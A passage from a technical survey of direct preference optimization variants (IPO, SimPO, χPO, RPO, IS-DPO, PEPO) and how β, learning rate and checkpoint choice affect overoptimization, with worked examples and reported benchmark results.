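A finite target can also be too small. Chen and colleagues show that IPO ranks every pair correctly only if the target exceeds the reference model's largest error. With β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats, so if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 20 nats higher than for the chosen one, a policy with zero IPO loss still has a gap of 15 nats in the wrong direction.

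IPO addresses one-sided labels but not poor coverage or likelihood displacement. This may be why its measured performance declines less than DPO's in some experiments but not all.

### Penalizing length

A small length difference between chosen and rejected responses can make a DPO policy's answers much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. The chosen responses were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones on average, but the trained policies' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

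Their remedy subtracts α times the response's length from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation gives

loss = −log σ(m + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|)).

The length difference now explains part of each preference, so the policy learns less from pairs in which the longer response was chosen. With α = 0.01, the factor σ that scales the gradient starts at 0.35 instead of 0.5 when the chosen response is 60 tokens longer than the rejected one, and at 0.65 when it is 60 tokens shorter.

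At a given β, the penalty shortened responses considerably without significantly changing the win rate, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favor long answers. Policies trained with the penalty and a small β wrote answers as long as those of standard DPO at β = 0.5, and their win rates were up to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summarization. These policies had also drifted further from the reference model, so the comparison controls for length but not KL divergence. Park and colleagues used values of α from 0.005 to 0.5 across their experiments, so developers need to tune it for their own data.

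Park and colleagues also followed two dialogue runs for two epochs. Standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its answers were already nearly twice as long as the SFT model's. The penalized run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than the standard run. Its answers were about half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. Halving the length would by itself roughly halve the total KL divergence, so the divergence per token fell much less than the total.

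This run suggests that a length penalty can delay the peak. But the penalty does not reliably prevent the decline, which persisted in Rafailov and colleagues' length-corrected summarization runs.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes likelihoods so that they are less sensitive to length. This method shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance, especially on reasoning.

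### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model and use the average log-probability per token as the reward. Their loss is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ),

where γ is a target margin. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens at an average of −0.6 nats and the rejected one has 50 tokens at −0.8. Their total log-probabilities are −60 and −40, so a loss based on totals would treat the pair as badly misranked and push up the longer response. On averages, the chosen response is already ahead by 0.2 nats per token.

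With β = 2 and γ = 1, the expression inside σ is 2 · 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, and the loss is 1.04. The loss falls to 0.693 when the chosen response is ahead by γ/β, or 0.5 nats per token. It keeps falling as the lead grows further, so γ doesn't cap the lead as IPO's target does. A larger γ increases the gradient at any given lead. SimPO's β multiplies a per-token average instead of a sum, so its usual values of 2 to 2.5 are not comparable with DPO's.

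Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback after SFT. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 15.1% for DPO and 21.5% for SimPO. SimPO's rate fell to 16.8% when the target margin γ was set to 0. Without length normalization, the model produced long, repetitive text and the rate fell to 11.9%. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO's answers averaged 1,825 characters and DPO's 1,837, so normalization does not necessarily make answers much shorter than DPO's.

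SimPO can overoptimize too. As Meng and colleagues raised the target margin γ, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate rose and then fell. They report a reasonably small KL divergence from the reference model, but measured it on chosen responses from the dataset rather than on the policy's own samples. They also warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates.

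SimPO has no reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) explain in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that its loss, apart from γ and length normalization, follows from maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus. For a finite set of responses, this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution over all of them, so it favors randomness and does not pull the policy back toward the SFT model.

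The tests of this objective used online reinforcement learning on Pythia models, with one seed per configuration. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models of all three sizes overoptimized at every entropy coefficient. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT version even when the learning rate was lowered to 5 × 10⁻⁸, although training with a KL penalty was stable at 10⁻⁶.

These results do not show that offline SimPO fails in the same way. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and target margin help stabilize it. In their DPO run, the reference model's log-ratio between chosen and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range, so a constant γ might have a similar effect. But they plotted batch averages, which can hide large differences between pairs.

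### Moving the reference model

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* keeps the reference model but updates it during training. The paper calls the resulting methods trust-region DPO, IPO and KTO, and gives two update rules for the reference model's weights, θ_ref:

- Blending, after every step: θ_ref ← w · θ + (1 − w) · θ_ref
- Replacement, after a fixed number of steps: θ_ref ← θ

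Here θ is the policy's weights and w is a number between 0 and 1. The motivation for updating the reference model is that the DPO loss flattens as margins grow, which may make it hard to reverse an early fall in the probability of dataset responses. Updating the reference brings margins back toward zero, where the loss has more curvature.

KL divergence from the original model can still grow, because the loss compares the policy only with a recent copy of itself. If the weights moved at a steady rate, a blended reference would trail the policy by (1 − w)/w steps, or two-thirds of a step at w = 0.6. Replacing the reference also removes IPO's limit on the total change. With a target of 5 nats and two replacements, the difference in log-ratios can reach 15 nats, 5 in each of the three stages. In experiments with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, ordinary DPO needed β = 0.01 to drift as far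 as the trust-region versions did at β = 0.03.

The extra drift did less harm than it would under ordinary DPO. GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. The ordinary and trust-region methods scored about the same at small KL divergences. At larger ones, the ordinary methods' scores declined earlier, and the trust-region methods' scores reached a higher peak. At equal KL divergence, the trust-region policies also gave higher probability to both chosen and rejected responses, which suggests that less probability had moved to responses outside the data.

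The gains depend heavily on the settings. For Pythia 2.8B on dialogue, blending with w = 0.6 won 42.4% of comparisons with DPO and lost 32.4%, but replacing the reference every 64 steps won 29.6% and lost 51.0%. On summarization, w = 0.8 lost 75.4% of comparisons. For Pythia 6.9B, w = 0.6 lost more often than it won on both tasks. Llama 3 8B did best with much faster updates, at w = 0.8 or a replacement every 32 steps. With these settings, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about 27% for DPO, compared with 18.2% for ordinary DPO, and between 28% and 30% for IPO, compared with 14.4% for ordinary IPO. The figures for ordinary DPO and IPO came from Meng and colleagues' paper, not from new runs.

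### How far the losses differ after tuning

Some of these gains may reflect poorly tuned baselines. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight losses, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. With Mistral 7B and the datasets Meng and colleagues had used, IPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.5% and SimPO 23.1%, whereas Meng and colleagues had reported 11.8% for IPO and 21.5% for SimPO.

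With Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries, seven of the eight losses gave win rates between 90% and 93%. The losses differed more with Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions, where pairwise losses did better than pointwise ones. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, IPO or SimPO, depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one separately. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, win rates were 19.0% to 21.5% for the four pairwise losses and 13.5% to 17.3% for the four pointwise losses.

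Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use up a model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which does not change their order. Such shifts do not affect pairwise losses. This also permits likelihood displacement, but the pairwise losses evidently kept their lead on these benchmarks despite it.

The study compares each loss at its best settings, so it provides little evidence about how quickly quality falls when β is too small or training is too long. A loss could match DPO's peak quality and still lose less quality at a bad setting. The study does plot quality against KL divergence for Llama 3.1 8B, where pairwise losses tended to score higher than pointwise ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

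### Effects on drift, quality and the peak

Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence separates better use of the data from weaker training.

| Change | Drift | Quality at equal drift | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO instead of DPO | Usually lower at the same β | No clear advantage after tuning | Shifts to a different β or training time |
| Length penalty | Lower in total, largely because responses are shorter | Mixed results | Later in one dialogue run |
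| SimPO instead of DPO | No reliable evidence of a reduction | No clear advantage after tuning | Depends on γ as well as β |
| Moving reference | Higher at the same β | Better at large KL divergences for Pythia 2.8B | Higher, and at a larger KL divergence |

There is direct evidence of better quality at equal drift only for the moving reference, and it comes from one small model and an automated judge. IPO appears mainly to change which settings reach peak quality. That can help a developer who can do only a few training runs, but ordinary DPO may do as well after a careful search over β and the learning rate. A length penalty is worth trying when responses grow longer without becoming more useful.

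## Pessimistic and SFT-regularized losses

DPO with an added SFT term, χPO and PEPO are pessimistic methods, meaning they assume low rewards for responses that the data cover poorly. Each has a proven guarantee against overoptimization: roughly, given enough preference pairs, the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy whose responses the data cover well. IS-DPO instead reweights the pairs, and its theorem is about the loss, not the quality of the trained policy.

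### An SFT term from an adversarial reward

Many different reward functions fit a finite set of pairs about equally well. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prepare for the worst of them by imagining an adversary. For each policy π, the adversary picks the reward r that minimizes

η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r).

Here L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of r on the pairs, "base" is a baseline distribution of responses, and η sets the adversary's strength. The adversary can lower the reward of a response that is in no pair without changing L(r), but lowering the reward of a response that people clearly preferred increases L(r). The method then picks the policy that does best against this adversary.

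Training against an adversary would be difficult. The problem becomes much simpler if choosing the reward first and the policy second gives the same answer. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the closed form behind DPO, and the value of E[r] − β · KL is β · log Z(x). Subtracting the reward of a baseline response y leaves

β · log Z(x) − r(x, y) = −β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Since π_ref is fixed, the whole contest reduces to minimizing

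DPO loss − ηβ · E_base[log π(y|x)].

The second term is an ordinary SFT loss on the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the baseline and call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain a single preference pair, in which A is preferred to B. DPO's loss is lowest when B has zero probability, no matter how the rest is split between A and C. A policy that produces A half the time and C half the time is therefore optimal, even though its average reward is 0.5, lower than the reference model's 0.675. RPO's SFT term removes this ambiguity, and the optimal policy under RPO always produces A.

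With the weighting in the formula, the gradient raises the chosen log-probability with weight β · (σ(−m) + η) and lowers the rejected one with weight β · σ(−m). Liu and colleagues set η to 0.005, so at the start of training the SFT term adds only 1% to the weight on the chosen log-probability. The SFT term's weight matches DPO's once the margin reaches about 5.3. An SFT term this small therefore matters mainly late in training, on pairs that the implicit reward already ranks correctly.

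The theorem bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of any well-covered policy. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of preference pairs, and grows with the square of a coverage coefficient, which measures how far reward errors on the data carry over to the well-covered policy. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards and a set of candidate reward functions that is convex or behaves like a convex set. In a convex set, any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. The convexity condition justifies swapping the order in which the policy and the reward function are optimized, and it is the most disputed part of the result.

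RPO did slightly better than DPO in the experiments. Liu and colleagues retrained two Zephyr models, one based on Mistral 7B and one on Gemma 7B. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model. With 150 examples each, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the Mistral model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the Gemma model. They also report that chosen responses kept a higher log-probability than under DPO, which they take as evidence of less overoptimization. However, an SFT term on those responses would raise their log-probability whether or not the policy's own answers improved.

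Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), introduced in 2024 by Cen, Mei and colleagues, adds a similar term to DPO. Huang and colleagues treat VPO and RPO as versions of the same "DPO+SFT" objective, and note that an online method reverses the sign of the term to encourage exploration. According to Barla and colleagues, the error bound for VPO still contains an all-policy coverage term, so it does not give the protection that RPO's theorem does.

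Reward-model distillation, by Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, trains explicit reward models and then trains the policy to reproduce the reward differences they predict. These differences are finite, so the margin has a finite target even when every label for a pair agrees. Using an ensemble of reward models makes the method pessimistic. Barla and colleagues cite the paper's experiments as evidence that ensembles reduce overoptimization, but object that the method needs a separate reward-modeling step.

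### χPO and its bound on the probability ratio

χPO, the method that Huang and colleagues use to show that offline overoptimization is partly avoidable, changes one function in the DPO loss. Let z be π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO's implicit reward is β · log z, and χPO's is

β · (z + log z).

χPO also clips the margin to between −2R and 2R, where R is the range of the true reward, so a pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin passes 2R.

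The new function comes from adding a χ² divergence to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. The χ² divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient, the policy's average of z. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's responses, its average error on the policy's responses is at most about ε · √C(π). A penalty proportional to C(π) eventually exceeds this error. With a penalty of (β/2) · C(π), the error minus the penalty is at most ε²/(2β) for any policy, whereas a KL penalty guarantees no such limit.

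On its own, the χ² penalty would sometimes set a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the step from policy to reward that DPO relies on. The KL term prevents this, and the proof holds for any positive KL weight.

A short argument shows how the linear term limits drift. Probabilities add up to one, so at least one response has z ≤ 1, and for that response z + log z is at most 1. At the exact optimum, the implicit rewards of two responses differ by at most R, so z + log z is at most 1 + R/β for every response. When z is above 1 its logarithm is positive, and therefore

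z ≤ 1 + R/β.

The same argument for DPO bounds only log z, so z ≤ exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, χPO can make a response at most 11 times as likely as under the reference model, while DPO can make it up to 22,000 times as likely. At β = 0.05, the limits are 21 times for χPO and 485 million times for DPO.

The bound also limits the KL divergence of χPO's optimal policy from the reference policy to log(1 + R/β), or 3.0 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.05. In Song and colleagues' summarization runs, DPO policies with the same β reached 45 nats or more. A trained network may not be at the optimum and can exceed the limit, but the same β clearly regularizes much more strongly in χPO than in DPO.

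The new function also changes how the loss responds to likelihood displacement. In the worked pair from the first section, both versions had a DPO margin of 1.0 and a loss of 0.313. When the chosen response gains 3 nats, χPO's margin is 3.0 before clipping, which would give a loss of 0.048. When it loses 7 nats, the margin is still 1.0 and the loss 0.313. Unlike DPO, χPO therefore rewards keeping the chosen response likely. But once both responses have become much less likely than under the reference model, z is close to zero and the two losses are nearly identical, so χPO does little to reverse displacement that has already happened.

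Up to constants, the theorem bounds the shortfall from any comparison policy π* by

ε · √C(π*) + β · C(π*) + ε²/β.

The middle term is the loss from too much caution, and the last is the overoptimization that remains. The best β balances them at about ε/√C(π*), but calculating it requires knowing how well the data cover π*, a policy that nobody has found yet. Setting β proportional to ε avoids this requirement, but the bound then grows with C(π*) instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues say that it is unclear how to choose the best β from data.

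### Four responses and a wrong guess

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and χPO with one prompt and four responses. The version of their example here uses 10 preference pairs and β = 0.1.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

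The developer knows that one of the two reward functions is correct but not which one. The reference model generates the 20 responses in the pairs, and there is a 12% chance that none of them is Good or Bad. If none is, the pairs fit both functions equally well, and training may select the wrong one.

DPO multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and normalizes. The weights are 0.5 · e⁵ = 74.2 for Safe, 0.05 · e¹⁰ = 1,101 for Bad, 0.05 for Good and 0.4 for Poor. Their sum is 1,176, so Bad gets a probability of 0.94.

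χPO solves z + log z = r/β − c for each response, with the constant c chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. Here c is 3.18, which gives z = 1.45 for Safe, 5.17 for Bad and 0.04 for the other two.

| Policy | Safe | Good | Bad | Poor | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

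DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the data, Safe and Poor, even though people usually preferred Safe. χPO raises the probability of Safe. A larger β would have helped DPO, but even the best β for this case, about 0.56, brings the true reward to only 0.34.

χPO's caution costs reward when the guess happens to be right. If training had settled on the correct function, DPO would have reached a true reward of 0.97 and χPO only 0.62. Averaged over the two guesses, DPO gets 0.50 and χPO 0.49. Here pessimism works like insurance. It prevents the worst outcome without improving the average.

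### Why the SFT term needs convexity

Huang and colleagues argue that adding an SFT term to DPO is not enough to prevent overoptimization, because language models do not satisfy the convexity condition. The average of two networks' implicit rewards may not correspond to any setting of the weights. They report that DPO+SFT also fails in the four-response example.

With only two candidate reward functions, there are two possible policies. Safe has the same probability under both policies, and so does Poor. These are the only responses in the data, so the SFT term has the same value for both policies and cannot help choose between them.

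The result changes if the set of candidate reward functions is convex, so that it also includes every weighted average of the two. All of these candidates fit the pairs equally well, but the SFT term now favors the policy that leaves the most probability for Safe and Poor. That policy comes from the equal average, which gives both Good and Bad a reward of 0.5. It gives Safe a probability of 0.83 and Good and Bad 0.08 each. Its true reward is 0.50 whichever of the two original functions is correct, which is much better than χPO's worst case.

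The set of policies a neural network can represent is not convex, but it contains far more than two policies. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee for DPO+SFT, but it does not show that the SFT term fails in ordinary training.

### χPO on summarization

To test χPO, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts, with three seeds per setting and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates at the end of training, with standard errors.

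| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO was much more tolerant of a small β and of long training. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never won after four epochs, while χPO's still won about half the time. With the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the two methods were about equal. χPO also lost 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at that β, so it reduced overoptimization without eliminating it.

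χPO's policies had a much lower KL divergence than DPO's at the same β, as the bound on z would suggest. The experiment does not compare the methods at equal KL divergence, so it cannot separate better use of the data from stronger regularization.

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to corrupted or privacy-protected labels. It replaces χPO's logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, but for ordinary labels the squared difference is at most 1, so a single wrong label can do only limited damage.

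### IS-DPO

IS-DPO tries to restore the KL penalty that DPO loses as the policy drifts away from the responses in the data. Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another, by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on each pair by

w = (π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) · (π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

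If the reference model generated the pairs and can produce the same responses as the trained model, the weighted loss is provably an unbiased estimate of the loss online DPO would have on fresh samples. The gradient of the weighted squared term also points in the same direction as the KL gradient. The theorem does not bound the shortfall in true reward.

Products of probability ratios can become very large, so a few pairs could dominate training. Capping w at a constant ε limits their influence, which makes the estimate biased but much less noisy. The paper's formula is max(w, ε), which would set a minimum weight and leave large weights unchanged, but its text describes a cap, which is min(w, ε). In the experiments, log ε = 1 (ε ≈ 2.7) gave the highest win rate.

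In the earlier coverage example with responses A, B and C, the drifted policy writes C 80% of the time, but only 2% of pairs from the reference model contain it. An A–B pair gets a weight of 0.04, and an A–C pair gets 2.7, capped from 16. Pairs with C then account for 57% of the total weight, so training can correct the drift towards C. If the dataset contained no pairs with C, weighting could not supply the missing information.

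The weights also shrink when both responses lose probability. In the first section's worked pair, w is 0.018 when the chosen response gains probability and about 4 · 10⁻¹¹ when it loses 7 nats, so the second version contributes almost nothing to training. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average probability ratio fell during training, and they describe the result as implicit early stopping. The small weights prevent further damage from those pairs, but they also leave almost no gradient to restore the lost probability.

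In two-epoch summarization runs at β = 0.01, RPO and length-penalized DPO overoptimized as ordinary DPO did, while χPO and IS-DPO did not. IS-DPO's drift leveled off at d ≈ 5.5, a KL divergence of about 30 nats. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO drifted further than the other methods and had a higher win rate, so it does not simply hold the policy closer to the reference model.

### PEPO

PEPO measures uncertainty by training several policies and seeing where they disagree. Barla and colleagues split the pairs into L separate subsets and train one policy on each. The loss is DPO's with a small positive number added to the margin, which makes each policy slightly less confident. At generation time, PEPO combines them as

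π_out(y|x) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x) · exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)).

Each policy's implicit reward is determined only up to a constant for a given prompt, so the correction ζ_ℓ is used to put the rewards of the different policies on a common scale. It is policy ℓ's average log-ratio on the other subsets' responses to the same prompt. In deployment, a user's prompt usually appears in none of the subsets, so there are often no responses to average over.

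Ignoring the correction, suppose one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The minimums are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which become 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14 after normalization. Averaging the policies would have given C a probability of 0.25. With the minimum, a response gets a high probability only if every policy gives it one, so C gains little when a single policy mistakenly rates it highly.

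Rejection sampling avoids normalizing over all possible texts, which is impossible. The algorithm draws a response from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies assigns to it, divided by the probability under the policy that drew it. In the example, it would accept 70% of draws. With real language models, the strict minimum can reject so many responses that Barla and colleagues used a milder rule for their timing comparison, replacing the minimum with the average probability minus 0.1 standard deviations. Their main experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

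The theorem bounds the shortfall by a quantity proportional to √(C*/n), where C* is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. Unlike χPO's best bound, it does not require knowing C* in advance. But the proof is tabular, meaning that it treats every response separately, so the bound also grows with the number of possible responses. For one prompt with 20 possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires an ensemble of 32 policies. If the possible responses were all the 50-token texts a language model could write, it would require about 3,800 policies and more pairs than anyone could collect.

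Barla and colleagues found that two or three policies were enough. With L = 3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and L = 2 for the 7-billion-parameter models, PEPO's win rates rose and then stabilized, whereas DPO's rose and then fell. Larger ensembles did worse on the 7-billion-parameter models because each policy had fewer pairs to learn from. The policies share a frozen base model and differ only in small adapters, so they need little extra memory.

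PEPO's main practical drawback is that it does not produce a single checkpoint. Every response requires running all the policies, which slows generation, and there is no single model to continue training. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend PEPO only as the last step of a training pipeline.

### Pairs written by other models

χPO's guarantee requires pairs from the reference model because the method uses z as its measure of uncertainty, and z does not show how often a response appears in data from another source.

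Barla and colleagues show how χPO can fail in an example with three responses. The best response has an average reward 0.5 higher than the others and makes up 93% of the data, but its probability under the reference model is only 0.025%. The data are therefore enough to identify it as the best, but χPO handles it as if the data barely covered it. With β = 0.001, the bound on z is 1 + 0.5/0.001 = 501, so even with perfectly estimated rewards, χPO could give the best response a probability of only about 12%. PEPO learned to choose it because the policies trained on separate subsets of the data agreed.

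χPO assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the preference pairs. UltraFeedback and similar datasets violate this assumption to some degree, although SFT on their responses before χPO would reduce the mismatch. IS-DPO has the same weakness, since its weights are correct only if the assumption holds.

The same objection seems too strong when Barla and colleagues apply it to RPO. RPO's loss needs only samples from the baseline distribution, such as the chosen responses in the dataset, and not the probabilities with which other models generated them. RPO's theorem also allows pairs from any source that covers the comparison policy, so convexity is the more serious limitation.

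### Results where papers tested each other's methods

Two of the papers each compare several of these methods under the same conditions. The upper three rows of the table come from Nguyen and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.2 3B for one epoch with β = 0.05. The lower two rows come from Barla and colleagues, who trained on UltraFeedback and compared each method at its best epoch.

| Test | DPO | DPO+SFT | χPO | IS-DPO | PEPO |
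|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues, win rate over chosen responses | 71.1% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 5.81% | 5.77% | 6.85% | 6.33% | – |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.39 | 5.29 | 5.09 | 5.44 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Llama 8B, win rate over initial model | – | 69.7% | 70.7% | – | 76.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Mistral 7B, win rate over initial model | – | 72.4% | 82.8% | – | 87.2% |

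DPO with an SFT term scored below plain DPO on all three tests by Nguyen and colleagues, which contradicts the small gains that Liu and colleagues reported. χPO's results depended on the task. It curbed drift and avoided overoptimization in the separate summarization experiment at β = 0.01, but scored about 4 points below DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. It did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, but each win rate there has a standard error of about 0.8 points with 805 prompts, so the difference could be noise.

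PEPO leads χPO by 4 to 5 points, which is larger than the sampling error of the difference. However, picking each method's best epoch on the test itself compares only their peak quality, not how much quality each loses afterwards. It also requires measuring quality during training, which these methods are supposed to make less necessary.

Nguyen and colleagues used one β for every method, which makes their comparison harder to interpret. At the start of training, χPO's gradient is twice as large as DPO's for the same β, and later its linear term restrains the policy much more. A β of 0.05 may have been reasonable for DPO but too high for χPO, which could explain why χPO lost on the dialogues. On summaries, however, Huang and colleagues found that χPO did better at 0.05 than at 0.005 after one epoch, so β probably has to be tuned separately for each task as well as each method.

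## Setting the strength of training and choosing when to stop

The same loss can improve or worsen a policy, depending on how far training moves it. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary DPO, varying only β and the learning rate. They compared the results partly by Elo, a rating computed from pairwise comparisons. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting scored about 295 points above the worst, enough to win 84.5% of comparisons against it. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst settings scored below the SFT model.

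### Why β does not determine the final drift

In the RLHF objective, β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. It would control the final KL divergence if training reached the optimum, but DPO runs stop well before that, so the final divergence also depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the optimizer.

Under plain gradient descent, the first steps are proportional to β, so a larger β moves the policy faster at first. Most developers instead use a version of Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. This cancels the factor β, so early in training the policy moves at about the same speed whatever β is.

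β begins to matter as margins grow, because pairs with wide margins contribute less to the gradient. A pair's weight σ(−m) falls to half its starting value when the difference in log-ratios reaches log 3/β. That is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01. A run at β = 0.01 may end before many pairs get that far, in which case the learning rate and the number of updates largely determine the drift.

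Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against the learning rate divided by β, a ratio that rises as training becomes more aggressive. For each loss, the curves for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters looked similar apart from small horizontal shifts. The best ratio still varied a lot between tasks and models. For DPO, it was 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the 3-billion-parameter model on summarization and 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 8-billion-parameter model on general instructions. Mistral 7B did best at 6 × 10⁻⁵ on the same instruction data.

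The number of updates is the number of pairs times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. Mahadik and colleagues used 128 pairs per batch, so one epoch took about 2,000 updates on their main dataset and 469 on UltraFeedback. Doubling the batch size halves the number of updates per epoch, which usually reduces drift unless the learning rate rises too. They did not vary the batch size, so their results do not show how large this effect is.

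Developers who train low-rank adapters also have to choose the rank. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, usually multiplied by α/r, to each weight matrix, where r is the rank and α is a constant. The rank limits the directions in which the weights can change, but not how far they can move. Doubling r with α fixed also halves the multiplier, so a difference between ranks may come from the change in step size. A low rank is not enough to prevent overoptimization. Barla and colleagues used rank 16, and their DPO policies still got worse after a few epochs.

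### Searching for β and the learning rate together

β and the learning rate interact, so tuning them one at a time can miss good combinations. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a two-stage search that first varies β at a single learning rate, then tries other rates for the two best values of β. This takes fewer runs than testing every combination, but it can discard a β that would have worked well at a different rate.

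A failure at one combination of hyperparameters doesn't show which of them was set wrong. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained at β = 0.05 began to end its responses with counting sequences or endless repetition, so the researchers raised β to 0.2. Their learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times the highest rate in Gorbatovski and colleagues' DPO grid, so lowering it might have worked as well.

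Settings also transfer poorly between models and datasets. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine settings by chat quality at each model size. The rankings for the two smallest models resembled each other but were negatively correlated with those for the three larger ones. The best setting on their main dataset was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback for both the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

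Short runs on the target model were more useful. The ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, and was least reliable for the largest model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end, while the one carried over from the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst. Early results may be informative partly because the first 30% of updates account for 46% of the summed learning rate under a schedule with a 10% warm-up and a linear decay.

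In simulations based on these runs, search methods that learn from earlier results usually beat random search when the budget allowed about 16 full runs, but did no better when it allowed only two. So a small project may do just as well with a simple grid.

### Choosing a checkpoint, with invented numbers

A practical search can go as follows:

1. Train a coarse grid with three or four values each of β and the learning rate, and save at least four checkpoints per epoch.
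2. Measure the KL divergence and win rate of every checkpoint on the same held-out prompts, and plot one against the other.
3. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.
4. List the checkpoints whose win rates are statistically level with the highest one.
5. Retest the least-drifted of these on fresh prompts, along with the apparent best, and keep the least-drifted one that is still level.

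The table shows part of such a grid, with numbers invented for illustration. Each cell gives a win rate on 1,000 prompts, followed by the KL divergence in nats in parentheses. The SFT model's win rate is 40%.

| β | Learning rate | 25% of epoch | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 45.1% (2) | 49.0% (5) | 51.2% (8) | 52.0% (9) |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 50.4% (6) | 54.0% (12) | 54.6% (19) | 54.1% (23) |
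| 0.03 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 47.9% (4) | 53.1% (10) | 54.9% (17) | 55.3% (22) |
| 0.03 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 54.2% (13) | 55.8% (28) | 52.6% (45) | 50.0% (58) |

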